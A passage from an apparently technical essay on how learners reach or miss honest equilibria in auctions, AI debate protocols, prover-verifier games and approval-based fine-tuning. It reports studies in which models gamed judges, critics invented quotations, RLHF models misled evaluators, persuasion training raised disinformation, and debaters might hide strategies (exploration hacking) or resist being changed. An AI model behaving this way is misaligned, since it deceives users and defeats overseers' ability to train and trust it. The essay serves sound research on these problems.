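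Players who always move towards their best reply reach the planner's outcome, and the reduced auction shows why. The low bidder gains 0.25(1 − x) from bidding truthfully, which is tiny but still positive when x is close to 1. A replicator learner moves at a speed proportional to that gain, so it almost stops. A best-reply learner's move depends only on which bid is better, so it moves just as fast however small the gain is. It therefore needs payoff estimates precise enough to detect that gain.

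Slower learning sometimes eliminates weakly dominated strategies. Bernergård and Mohlin (2019), in *Evolutionary Selection against Iteratively Weakly Dominated Strategies*, give conditions under which the replicator dynamics and similar processes eliminate them, and apply these conditions to first-price auctions and price competition.

Another approach is to choose mechanisms with no bad equilibria to get stuck in. Saijo, Cason and Sjostrom (2003) point out in *Secure Implementation Experiments* that almost all mechanisms with a dominant truthful strategy have a continuum of Nash equilibria. They call for "secure" mechanisms, in which truth-telling is a dominant strategy and every Nash equilibrium also gives the outcome the planner wants. In their laboratory experiments, people played the dominant strategy more often when the mechanism had a unique Nash equilibrium than when it had many.

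Their example of a secure mechanism is a Groves mechanism for people who each have one favourite outcome and like others less the further away they are. Suppose two neighbours must choose the brightness of a shared light, and each loses the square of the distance from their favourite level. The planner sets the light to the average of their reports and charges each neighbour the loss that the other's report implies. A neighbour who misreports by e moves the light by e/2 from the level that minimises their total loss, which costs them

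2 × (e/2)² = e²/2,

whatever the other neighbour reports. Every lie is costly, so truth is strictly dominant. Such mechanisms are rare, and a second-price auction isn't one of them.

### People and language models as bidders

Unlike learning algorithms, which tend to bid too low, people usually err by bidding too high. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) summarise a 2017 experiment by Shengwu Li in which about half of bids in second-price auctions were truthful and about 40% were too high. Overbidding often does the bidder no harm. Someone who values an item at $10 and bids $11 loses money only if the highest rival bid falls between $10 and $11.

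People bid more truthfully in an ascending clock auction, where the price rises until only one bidder remains. They only have to decide whether to stay in at the current price, and they can easily see that they should leave once the price passes their value.

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, found the same effect in four language models. The models bid against two rivals for items worth between 0 and 49 to them. In sealed-bid auctions, their average bids were 0.5 to 5.3 below value, depending on the model. With a clock, the gap was 0.1 to 1.2. A prompt that laid out the possible outcomes also roughly halved the errors, although the models' written plans didn't show better understanding.

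Zhu and colleagues chose these older models, such as GPT-4o, because the models still made mistakes. More capable models were already close to truthful, and Shah and colleagues found that the reasoning model GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly its value. How much the auctioneer tells bidders may matter too. In *InfoBid* (2025), language models bid truthfully when they had full information but could become more cautious after learning that they were in a group with high values, even though the strength of the competition shouldn't affect bids in a second-price auction.

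Better models and clearer formats can correct these deviations, which come from misunderstanding the rules. The deviations provide little evidence about drift, because Shah and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues didn't train the models on the results of their auctions. If a developer did, a model that always lost would receive the same reward for bidding 0.1 as for bidding 0.5, so the reward would give it no reason to remain truthful. A clock auction has the same tie, since a bidder who is bound to lose can leave early without reducing its payoff.

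### Making truth strictly best

To keep the low bidder truthful, its bid has to affect its payoff regularly. Some markets ensure this without any help. If the rival draws a new value between 0 and 1 for each auction and bids it truthfully, a bidder who values the item at v and bids b misses profitable purchases or makes unprofitable ones, at an average cost of (v − b)²/2. Aggarwal and colleagues describe earlier work by Zhe Feng and others in which learners with changing values do converge to truth. (Kolumbus and Nisan note that Feng's learners also begin with a long phase of random bidding.)

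One remedy when values stay the same is a reserve price, a minimum price for the item. In the example, a fixed reserve of 0.4 would guarantee the auctioneer at least 0.4, but the low bidder would still lose with every bid. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that, for values drawn uniformly, with practically any fixed reserve the auctioneer earns less from learners than from truthful bidders in the same auction.

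A random reserve between 0 and 1 does better, but only for the high bidder. If the high bidder bids 0.7 instead of 1, it misses every sale with a reserve between 0.7 and 1, which costs it 0.3²/2 = 0.045 on average. The low bidder still loses to any rival bid above 0.5, so its bid still doesn't matter. Random bids from an outsider have the same limitation.

The low bidder sometimes needs a chance to buy without competition. Suppose that in a small share q of auctions, the auctioneer picks one of the two bidders by tossing a coin, draws a random price between 0 and 1, and sells to that bidder if their bid is at least the price. This is one way to run what Aggarwal and colleagues call a staircase auction. Bidding b instead of v now costs at least

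q(v − b)²/4

per auction on average. If q is 10%, a low bidder who bids 0.25 instead of 0.5 loses about 0.0016. The amount is tiny, but it doesn't vanish as the high bidder learns. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that learners that rarely use bids with poor average records become truthful in any auction where truth is strictly best, whatever their relative learning speeds.

The random sales are inefficient. With truthful bids, a quarter of them leave the item unsold and another quarter give it to the low bidder. They bring in 0.31 on average, compared with 0.50 for a truthful second-price auction. But with learners, a mixture with 10% random sales brings in 0.48, compared with 0.27 without random sales. The mixture also removes the reason to lie to one's agent. The user with a value of 0.4 who reports 1 would now face a rival bid of 0.5 and lose 0.1 in every ordinary auction.

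Aggarwal and colleagues show that the auctioneer can do better still by holding only random sales at first and only second-price auctions afterwards. The revenue lost to learning over T auctions then grows roughly as √T, instead of T^(3/4) for the best fixed rule. For a million auctions, ignoring constant factors, the loss is about 1,000 instead of about 32,000.

This schedule suits multiplicative-weights learners, whose bid probabilities stop changing once all their bids earn the same. Learners that keep switching at random would drift away from truthful bidding again after the random sales ended, so the auctioneer would have to continue the sales. Even then, the incentive to bid truthfully has to be large enough to outweigh the switching. In the reduced auction with 10% random sales, the low bidder underbids about 1.6% of the time at a switching rate of 0.0001, but about 13% at a rate of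 0.001.

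## Debate between AI systems

Peer prediction can reward models that share a mistake, whereas debate rewards a model for exposing another's mistakes. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and their rewards depend on which one the judge picks as the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way to train systems on questions that people can't answer unaided. They hoped that telling the truth would be the best way to win.

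### The game and its theorem

Both debaters see the question, and each gives an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the winner of this zero-sum game. After training, the developer can use the answers without running the debates.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Counting prime numbers shows how this could work. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice says 26. She must also say how many are in each half of the range, and she says 15 up to 50 and 11 above. There are really 10 above 50, so Bob challenges that half. Alice splits it again, Bob challenges the part with the false count, and after about seven splits they disagree about a single number, such as 91. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, so Alice loses. The judge only has to check the sums and test one number, and doubling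 the range would add only one more round.

Irving and colleagues' theorem generalises this to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. For each problem, there is a fast, mechanical judge under which optimal play gives the correct answer. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best move, and that the judge applies its rule without error. It doesn't show whether people could judge this well, or whether learners would find optimal play.

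*AI safety via debate* reports a small experiment in which a judge had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The two roles were assigned in advance, and the players chose their moves by searching ahead with full access to the judge. The result shows that honesty had the advantage in this game, but not that learners would discover that advantage.

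### When lying does just as well

Suppose every honest argument has a dishonest rebuttal that the judge finds equally convincing. Then no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only equilibrium, because dishonest debaters can get the same verdicts, and therefore the same rewards, as honest ones. Honesty can still be an equilibrium, in which both debaters tell the truth and neither contests it, but a debater who lies and keeps the argument going does no worse on average.

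The strength of the honest equilibrium depends on h, the share of questions on which the truth has no convincing rebuttal. If a liar loses 1 point on those questions and draws on the rest, it loses an average of h points per question. Honesty is then a strict equilibrium when h is 10%. If h is zero, it is at best neutrally stable, and debaters can drift into lying without losing any points.

More capable debaters may find rebuttals that weaker ones miss, so h could shrink during training. A defender of debate can reply that honest rebuttals are probably easier to find than dishonest ones, so learners might become honest first. Whether they do depends on the path of training, which we can't determine by analyzing the equilibria alone.

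### Forgetting how to catch a lie

*AI safety via debate* has a short section on whether equilibria are stable during training, and it describes a possible cycle:

1. Both debaters learn to be honest, and on the way they learn to point out flaws.
2. Once both are honest, they forget how to point out lies.
3. One of them goes back to lying, and wins for a while.

This resembles the cycle of lying and auditing, but the second step happens for a different reason. An auditor stops checking because checks cost money. Being able to spot lies doesn't lower a debater's reward, but it doesn't raise it either when there are no lies to spot, so forgetting is a form of drift. Exploration should help, because it produces occasional lies and a debater that can still catch them is rewarded. Training against a pool of earlier opponents has a similar effect, since some of them still lie. Irving and colleagues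 note that a pool doesn't always prevent cycles and isn't always needed. The first version of AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go by playing itself, used a pool, and later versions did not.

Another idea is to train the critic faster than the debater it criticises, but this alone helps little in the audit game. Starting from 1% lies and 1% audits, lying peaks at 90% if auditors and reporters learn at the same speed, and at 79% if auditors learn ten times as fast. No difference in speed brings the peak below about 77%. Faster auditors also stop checking sooner while lies are rare, so auditing has to recover from a lower rate when lying increases. Speed helps much more if exploration keeps some checking going while lies are rare.

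### Arguments too hard to refute

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half was false, but a debater with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it came up in debate experiments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem of obfuscated arguments with a number that is the product of two very large primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them, so he can only guess which range to challenge. If each challenge leads to ten smaller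 ranges, the chance that Bob guesses correctly six times in a row is one in a million.

The 2018 theorem is still correct, because a debater with unlimited computing power would find the factor. But for debaters that developers could train, the dishonest argument wins almost every time, so honesty is not an equilibrium of the game they play.

An earlier remedy was doubly-efficient debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) shows that the debater arguing for the correct answer can earn more even with limited computing power. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the debaters must write out the entire argument in a form that people can check. For a large program, the debaters would have to document how every part of the code works.

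### Prover-estimator debate

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own protocol, Alice, the prover, answers the question and argues for her answer. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each claim is to be true, so he no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if an answer drawn at random with Bob's probability agrees with hers.
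2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The protocol draws a set of true-or-false answers from Bob's probabilities and works out whether they support the original claim. If Bob's new probabilities contradict his old one in the direction Alice named, she gains on average and he loses. If she named the wrong direction, she loses.
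5. Alice picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most mistaken, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim.
6. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that the main claim is false, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency check. If she then picks a subclaim, says that 90% is too low and has a person judge it, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to pick one subclaim to attack and would have lost nine times out of ten.

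An honest Alice can still win if Bob wrongly denies her claim, because he must eventually contradict himself or disagree with the human judge. The stakes rise each round, so Alice wins more when Bob is caught than she lost earlier.

This works only if Bob can't overturn a good argument by being slightly wrong about many subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require ρ-stability, which means that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For example, the claim might be that most studies find a drug works, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. In a proof with ten steps that must all be right, ρ is 10, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 10% chance that the proof fails.

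ρ-stability is a property of an argument and does not describe whether learners return to an equilibrium after a disturbance. An argument can be ρ-stable even if learners never reach the game's honest equilibrium.

### What the proof guarantees

For a debate with d rounds of splitting, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. An honest prover that knows the answers to its own subclaims, and has a ρ-stable argument, can earn at least

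1/ρ^(d+1)

on average, whatever the estimator does. And for any prover, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average payoff to about the same amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. An estimator can do this even if the prover's arguments are obfuscated or not ρ-stable. If the only honest argument isn't ρ-stable, the honest prover may lose too, so the protocol gives up some true answers for the sake of safety.

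Together, these results imply that the prover is nearly always right in a Stackelberg equilibrium that it leads. In such an equilibrium, the prover commits to a strategy first and the other player gives its best reply. The prover is also mostly correct in every approximate equilibrium of this kind.

However, the incentive can be very small. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, an honest prover is guaranteed a payoff of only 1/256, or about 0.004. A prover that is right on 90% of questions instead of all of them loses about 0.0004 per debate, while the last round alone can change its payoff by up to 1. This still improves on the older recursive debate, where an opponent who challenges at random finds a single hidden flaw once in 1,000 debates if each of three rounds has ten subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training on ρ-stable arguments needs on the order of ρ^d debates, or 64 in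 this example, to give a useful signal.

The estimator also needs more computation than the prover. The bound on how much more, leaving out constant factors, is

q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²,

where q is the number of subclaims in each split, n is the length of the question and η is the extra payoff that a dishonest prover might still get. Raising q from two to five multiplies the bound by 1,280. The margin η must also be well below the honest prover's tiny reward, which raises the cost further.

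The proof shows that such an estimator exists, but not that training would find it. It constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting the estimator's probabilities wherever they differ detectably from the truth. Every correction requires the true answers, which debate is supposed to supply, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this procedure "cannot be run". The proof also does not cover two debaters that learn at the same time. The game is zero-sum, so if its equilibrium requires them to randomise, multiplicative weights would push them away from it, as in the audit game.

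*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol with stronger equilibrium guarantees, which hold in the worst case rather than on average over questions, and for a dominant-strategy equilibrium. In second-price auctions, however, learners did not reliably adopt even a dominant strategy.

### Provers that barely learned

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried prover-estimator debate with Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each debate was about one answer to a multiple-choice question on a long passage. Stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge.

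Guan and Hou trained the estimator in every iteration to match its probabilities to the stronger models' verdicts. They trained the prover in every fifth iteration with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several attempts and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They also used a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, here the original Llama.

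The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed near 0.6, with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its output probabilities hardly changed from the original model's. With the larger models, the estimator's errors still fluctuated and the prover's reward stayed near zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims were barely relevant to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level even though it could read the passage.

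According to the abstract, the agents "converge to degenerate strategies" that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, or collapse into uninformative equilibria. The data don't support this description. A prover that had learned to exploit the estimator would have earned a positive reward, and one that had converged to a new strategy would have moved away from the original model. Guan and Hou write that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. Their schedule gave the prover only about 20 updates in 100 iterations.

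The experiment is therefore evidence that these models did not reach the honest equilibrium. It doesn't show that they reached it and then lost it, or that a dishonest equilibrium attracted them. It also doesn't test the theorem, which assumes a prover that knows the answers to its subclaims and an estimator close to its best reply. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between incentives and gradient-based learning, but they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts as limitations, and any of these could also explain it. They sensibly propose making the verdicts reliable, training the estimator on good subclaims first, and only then training both sides together.

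### Who adapts to whom

Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover, so that the prover always faces a near-best reply. Work on a simpler game shows why the order matters.

In a prover-verifier game, a prover tries to make a verifier say yes whatever the truth is, and the verifier earns more for correct answers. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares eight versions that differ in who chooses a strategy first and when the players see the question. If the verifier commits to a strategy before either player sees the question, and the prover then adapts, the verifier in every equilibrium accepts valid proofs and can't be fooled. If both players choose at the same time, that outcome is still an equilibrium, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the prover, much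 like babbling in cheap talk.

If the prover chooses its strategy first, it does best by revealing nothing. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely to be correct, and that the prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the verifier gives to yes. If the prover reveals nothing, this probability stays at 50% and its loss is 0.69. If it proves the cases where yes is correct, the verifier can give yes a probability of 99% in those cases and 1% in the others, and the prover's average loss rises to 2.31. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone".

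Gradient descent provably finds the honest protocol in a simple version of the prover-verifier game in which both players learn at the same time. The prover has one message that it can send only when the answer is yes. The verifier comes to trust that message more than the others, so a prover with a true case does better by sending it. The prover doesn't take into account that sending this message makes the verifier more suspicious when it doesn't arrive. If the prover moves first, it does take this into account, and gradient descent ends with uninformative messages.

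In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the prover is supposed to lead, because the payoffs are different. That game is zero-sum, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues already reward a leading prover for being right. In Anil and colleagues' game, the payoffs don't sum to zero, so a leading prover can gain by keeping the verifier ignorant, even though both may end up with less than a perfect result.

The number of updates each player gets also doesn't determine which one leads. In their experiments, Anil and colleagues updated the verifier five times for every update of the prover, but the prover still treated the current verifier as fixed, so it didn't behave as a leader. In a zero-sum game, the difference between ignoring the follower's reaction and anticipating it mostly disappears. When the follower is already at its best reply, a small further adjustment changes neither side's payoff, so a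 slow prover moves in the same direction either way.

Anil and colleagues then froze the trained verifiers and trained the provers further to fool them. On a task of finding a coloured pattern in an image, every yes from the verifier was still correct, but a verifier that had trained with a helpful prover accepted false proofs every time. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) later applied the idea to language models, with one prover that helps and another that tries to mislead. It proves that a verifier-led equilibrium is necessary and sufficient for the verifier to accept valid solutions and reject false ones.

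### Debate training that raised accuracy

Early results with language models came from reading tests in which the debaters could see a story and the judge could see only the passages they quoted. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that the judge was more accurate after the debaters had trained. This doesn't show whether the debaters' own answers become more accurate, which is what a developer wants from the training.

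Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on difficult mathematics problems. One Gemini model played both a generator, which solved the problem, and a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker Gemini model judged each solution eight times. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The judge didn't learn, and the training used no correct answers.

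| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | As training continued |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | fell |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% | stayed near the peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | levelled off |

Without a critic, the generator learned to win the judge's approval, for example by adding comments made to look like the judge's own. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. (The next section covers this kind of training on approval.) Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and training on correct answers. It also made accuracy last, which is more useful because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

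Kenton and colleagues also looked for cycles. Strategies can keep changing even when the win rate is steady, so the team had generators play against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. For roughly the first 40% of training, later generators did better against the same critic. After that, neither side improved consistently, and there was no clear sign of cycling. This is the best evidence so far that debate training with large models can stabilize.

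Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep the training stable. They also limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Replacing the critic with a model that didn't learn gave results no better than the judge alone, so the critic had to keep adapting to the generator.

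The state they reached wasn't fully honest, though. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. This is because the critic gets no reward for conceding, while a petty objection sometimes wins a vote or two. In Irving and colleagues' game, both debaters can support the same answer, but here the critic's reward always depends on the judge rejecting the solution. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic even invented quotations. Because accurate answers survived alongside a misleading critic, the outcome is closer to a hybrid equilibrium than to one in which both sides tell the truth.

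In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed the generator to give wrong answers. Training still brought it to about the same peak accuracy, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win. This suggests that accurate answers have a fairly large basin of attraction, meaning that training reaches them from many starting points. However, an instruction is easier to unlearn than a habit that comes from training.

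Results elsewhere have been less consistent. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the generator's accuracy rose but the critic increasingly misled the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate without training on programming problems and visual puzzles. Debate improved a standard score for the judge by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and tasks. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Developers who want to use debate should test for both conditions before training.

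### Why exploration needs a guarantee

A proof that honest play is optimal is useful to a developer only if training has come close to optimal play. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what a developer would have to show. Training must have reached an approximate equilibrium of the whole game, and the system must be right about nearly all questions in any such equilibrium. The system must also keep behaving this way once deployed, and a few mistakes must not be enough to cause a disaster.

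When rewards stop rising in debate training, the debaters have at most reached a local equilibrium, in which neither can raise its reward by making a small change to its behaviour. A better strategy may still exist that they have never tried, and reinforcement learning can't reward an argument that a debater never makes. Debaters could miss such a strategy by accident, or a capable model could avoid certain strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking.

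The safety case therefore needs an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't missing much reward by leaving strategies untried. UK AISI says that nobody yet knows how to get a robust one. Such a guarantee would help only if the reward favours true answers, since more exploration under a flawed reward may just uncover better ways to mislead the judge. The sketch concludes that its argument "is not strong with current techniques".

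Evidence that training can find the equilibrium in a reasonable time is also weak. UK AISI cites the fact that a computer can quickly solve leader-and-follower games small enough to write out as a table. A debate between language models is far too large to write out this way, and gradient descent may get stuck before it reaches the best strategies.

In its research agenda, UK AISI lists as an open question whether debate training reliably reaches equilibrium. Kenton and colleagues' results on this are encouraging, but only for mathematics problems and a game that needed word limits. The institute also asks whether obfuscated arguments arise in practice as the theory predicts, whether real arguments are ρ-stable enough, and how to design protocols that still work when human judges make systematic mistakes.

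UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* raises other open questions about the equilibria, including how varied and stable they are when an AI system chooses what to reveal, and whether debaters with other kinds of limited reasoning would have different equilibria from those in the existing proofs. It also asks what happens if a debater knows that it is in training and wants to avoid being changed. Such a debater might accept a lower reward now to protect its later behaviour, in which case the payoffs in the proofs would no longer describe its goals.

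## Language models fine-tuned for approval, sales or votes

In Kenton and colleagues' debate experiment, the model that trained without a critic learned to win the judge's approval while its accuracy fell. Much ordinary training is similar. A developer takes a model that already answers fairly honestly, collects judgements of its answers from people or from software that imitates them, and fine-tunes the model (trains it further) towards the answers that scored well. The judges usually don't change during training, so the model has no second learner to reach an equilibrium with. Whether it stays honest depends largely on the reward.

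### How a small habit grows

Suppose that a lie earns 0.5 more reward than an honest answer, perhaps because users like to hear that they are right. If x is the share of answers that are lies, the replicator equation gives

x' = 0.5x(1 − x).

The odds of lying, x/(1 − x), then grow by a factor of e^(0.5t) over a time t. A model that starts by lying in 1% of its answers lies in half of them at t = 9.2 and in 99% at t = 18.4. If it starts with one lie in a million answers, a rate 10,000 times lower, it takes three times as long to reach half, at t = 27.6.

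Developers often add a KL penalty, usually with the model as it was before fine-tuning as the reference model. If the penalty has weight B and the reference model lies at a rate x₀, training maximises

0.5x − B[x ln(x/x₀) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − x₀))].

Setting the derivative to zero shows where lying settles:

final odds = initial odds × e^(0.5/B).

| Penalty weight B | Factor applied to the odds | Final rate of lying from 1% | Final rate from one in a million |
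|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 60% | 0.015% |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 0.0007% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.0003% |

With a penalty, then, a rare habit stays permanently rarer than it would without one. But the penalty holds back good habits by the same factor, so at B = 0.5 a useful skill that earns 0.5 more reward would also rise only from 1% to 2.7%. The penalty also preserves the reference model's habits, honest or not. Q-learning's exploration term has the same form, with random choice as its reference, so it would pull a model choosing between honesty and lying towards lying half the time.

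These figures assume that a lie earns the same extra reward on every question, however common lies become, and that lying is a single habit that carries over from one question to the next. They also leave out the randomness of sampling. Training can reward a lie only if the model tells it, and a run that samples 100,000 answers has about a 10% chance of including a lie that the model tells once in a million answers.

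### Why rare habits may grow more slowly

Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses policy gradients, as GRPO does, to make answers with above-average rewards more likely. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an idea from population genetics to predict how this changes a model's behaviour. If a behaviour has prevalence π and an average reward advantage Ā, each batch of training changes its score inside the model by

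Δθ = κη · π · Ā,

where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. For two behaviours whose rewards differ by g, the log-odds L then change at a rate of

dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π).

Under the replicator equation, the log-odds would grow at the constant rate g. The extra factor π(1 − π) is close to zero for a rare behaviour, because a model rarely gets feedback on something it rarely does. With this factor, a one-in-a-million habit takes about 9,000 times as long as a 1% habit to reach half of all answers, compared with three times as long under the replicator equation. Lying still takes over if training continues indefinitely, but a real run may well stop before then.

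The Beam team checked a related equation, in which reward rises in proportion to the spread of rewards among the model's attempts at the same task. They fitted the constant on one run, then predicted the gains in each component of the reward across 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. Changes to the reward function also accurately predicted how far training suppressed misbehaviour. This is good evidence that this kind of selection operates in real training, although the 0.79 is for rewards in general, not lying in particular.

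Policy gradients also differ from the replicator equation when two behaviours earn the same reward. Suppose a model fails at a task 50% of the time, succeeds honestly 30% of the time and succeeds by cheating 20% of the time, and the reward doesn't distinguish the two kinds of success. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of honest to cheating successes would stay at 60 to 40 as failures disappeared. Under policy gradients, the more common kind of success gets more updates, so the ratio is about 83 to 17 by the time failures fall to 1%. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes this as a rich-get-richer effect. It helps honesty here because honest successes start out more common, and it would help cheating by just as much if the starting shares were swapped.

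Dishonesty can also spread without earning anything itself. If s measures how strongly an answer shows some trait and r is its reward, the replicator equation implies that the trait's average level T changes at a rate of

T' = Cov(r, s).

This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to follow traits under selection. Suppose users reward detailed answers and ignore sources, and 20% of answers are detailed at first. If 10% of detailed answers and 2% of brief ones cite an invented source, the overall rate starts at 3.6% and reaches 10% once training has made every answer detailed. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on small language models by giving them traits correlated with the quality their training rewarded. The equation closely matched the changes, and traits that never appeared in a model's answers neither rose nor fell.

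### Training on human approval

The standard way to train for approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare or rate answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model trains on those predictions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that models trained this way on an imperfect reward learned to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong. The tasks were question answering and programming, so the researchers could check people's judgements against the correct results.

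They then replaced the flawed reward with a perfect one, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In the question-answering task, the new reward did not encourage better explanations, and evaluators often said they were unsure. A developer who saw only approval ratings might therefore have preferred the model that misled people.

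A model may also become more indifferent to the truth without telling more outright lies. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of statements made without regard to whether they are true. It introduces an index of this indifference in models and distinguishes four forms of bullshit: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. Its tests include 2,400 scenarios involving 100 AI assistants. RLHF made the problem significantly worse, and prompting models to reason step by step increased empty rhetoric and paltering in particular. A checker that looks only for false statements would miss paltering, so training against such a checker could leave paltering in place.

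### Competing for customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics from product descriptions, campaign messages from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each product, candidate or article, 20 simulated people with different personalities read two messages and picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the majority's choice. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the readers thought of each message.

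They used two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen and Llama, and had GPT-4o look for deception in messages about products, candidates and articles that the training hadn't included. With text feedback, the results were:

| Task and type of deception | Model | Win rate against the original model | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
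| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The gains in persuasion also carried over to human readers, at least for sales. They chose the trained Llama's pitch over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

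The percentages in the abstract look more dramatic than the results in the table. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is an increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3-point gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these came from different training methods. When Llama was trained only on the winning pitches, its sales rose by 6.3 points and its misrepresentation by 5.7%.

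It is also unclear whether the audience's taste for falsehood caused the increases. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but won hardly more often than before. On social media, training only on the winning posts more than doubled Qwen's disinformation, from 1.66% to 3.97%. But choosing the better of two posts can at most double the share of a rare behaviour in the training data, because each post is compared with only one other. If the training articles resembled the test articles, something else must have contributed. Fine-tuning may have made Qwen less accurate in general, or the winning posts may have had a vivid style that led it to invent details. Fine-tuning a model on randomly chosen posts would help to separate these explanations.

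Llama's social media posts became both more popular and less deceptive, so competition doesn't always favour deception. However, Llama's posts were much more deceptive to begin with, and more than 5% still contained disinformation after training. Training was also short, with one pass through 1,024 examples per task, so the experiment shows the direction of change but not where longer training would lead.

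### Honesty that depends on the grader

A model that aims to please its grader will stay honest throughout training if the grader rewards honesty. It gives the same answers as a model that aims to tell the truth and earns the same reward, so training does not favour one over the other. Their answers differ only when the grader's preferences change or grading stops.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell them apart. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that described what different parties wanted. For example, one copy learned that its grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership preferred ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

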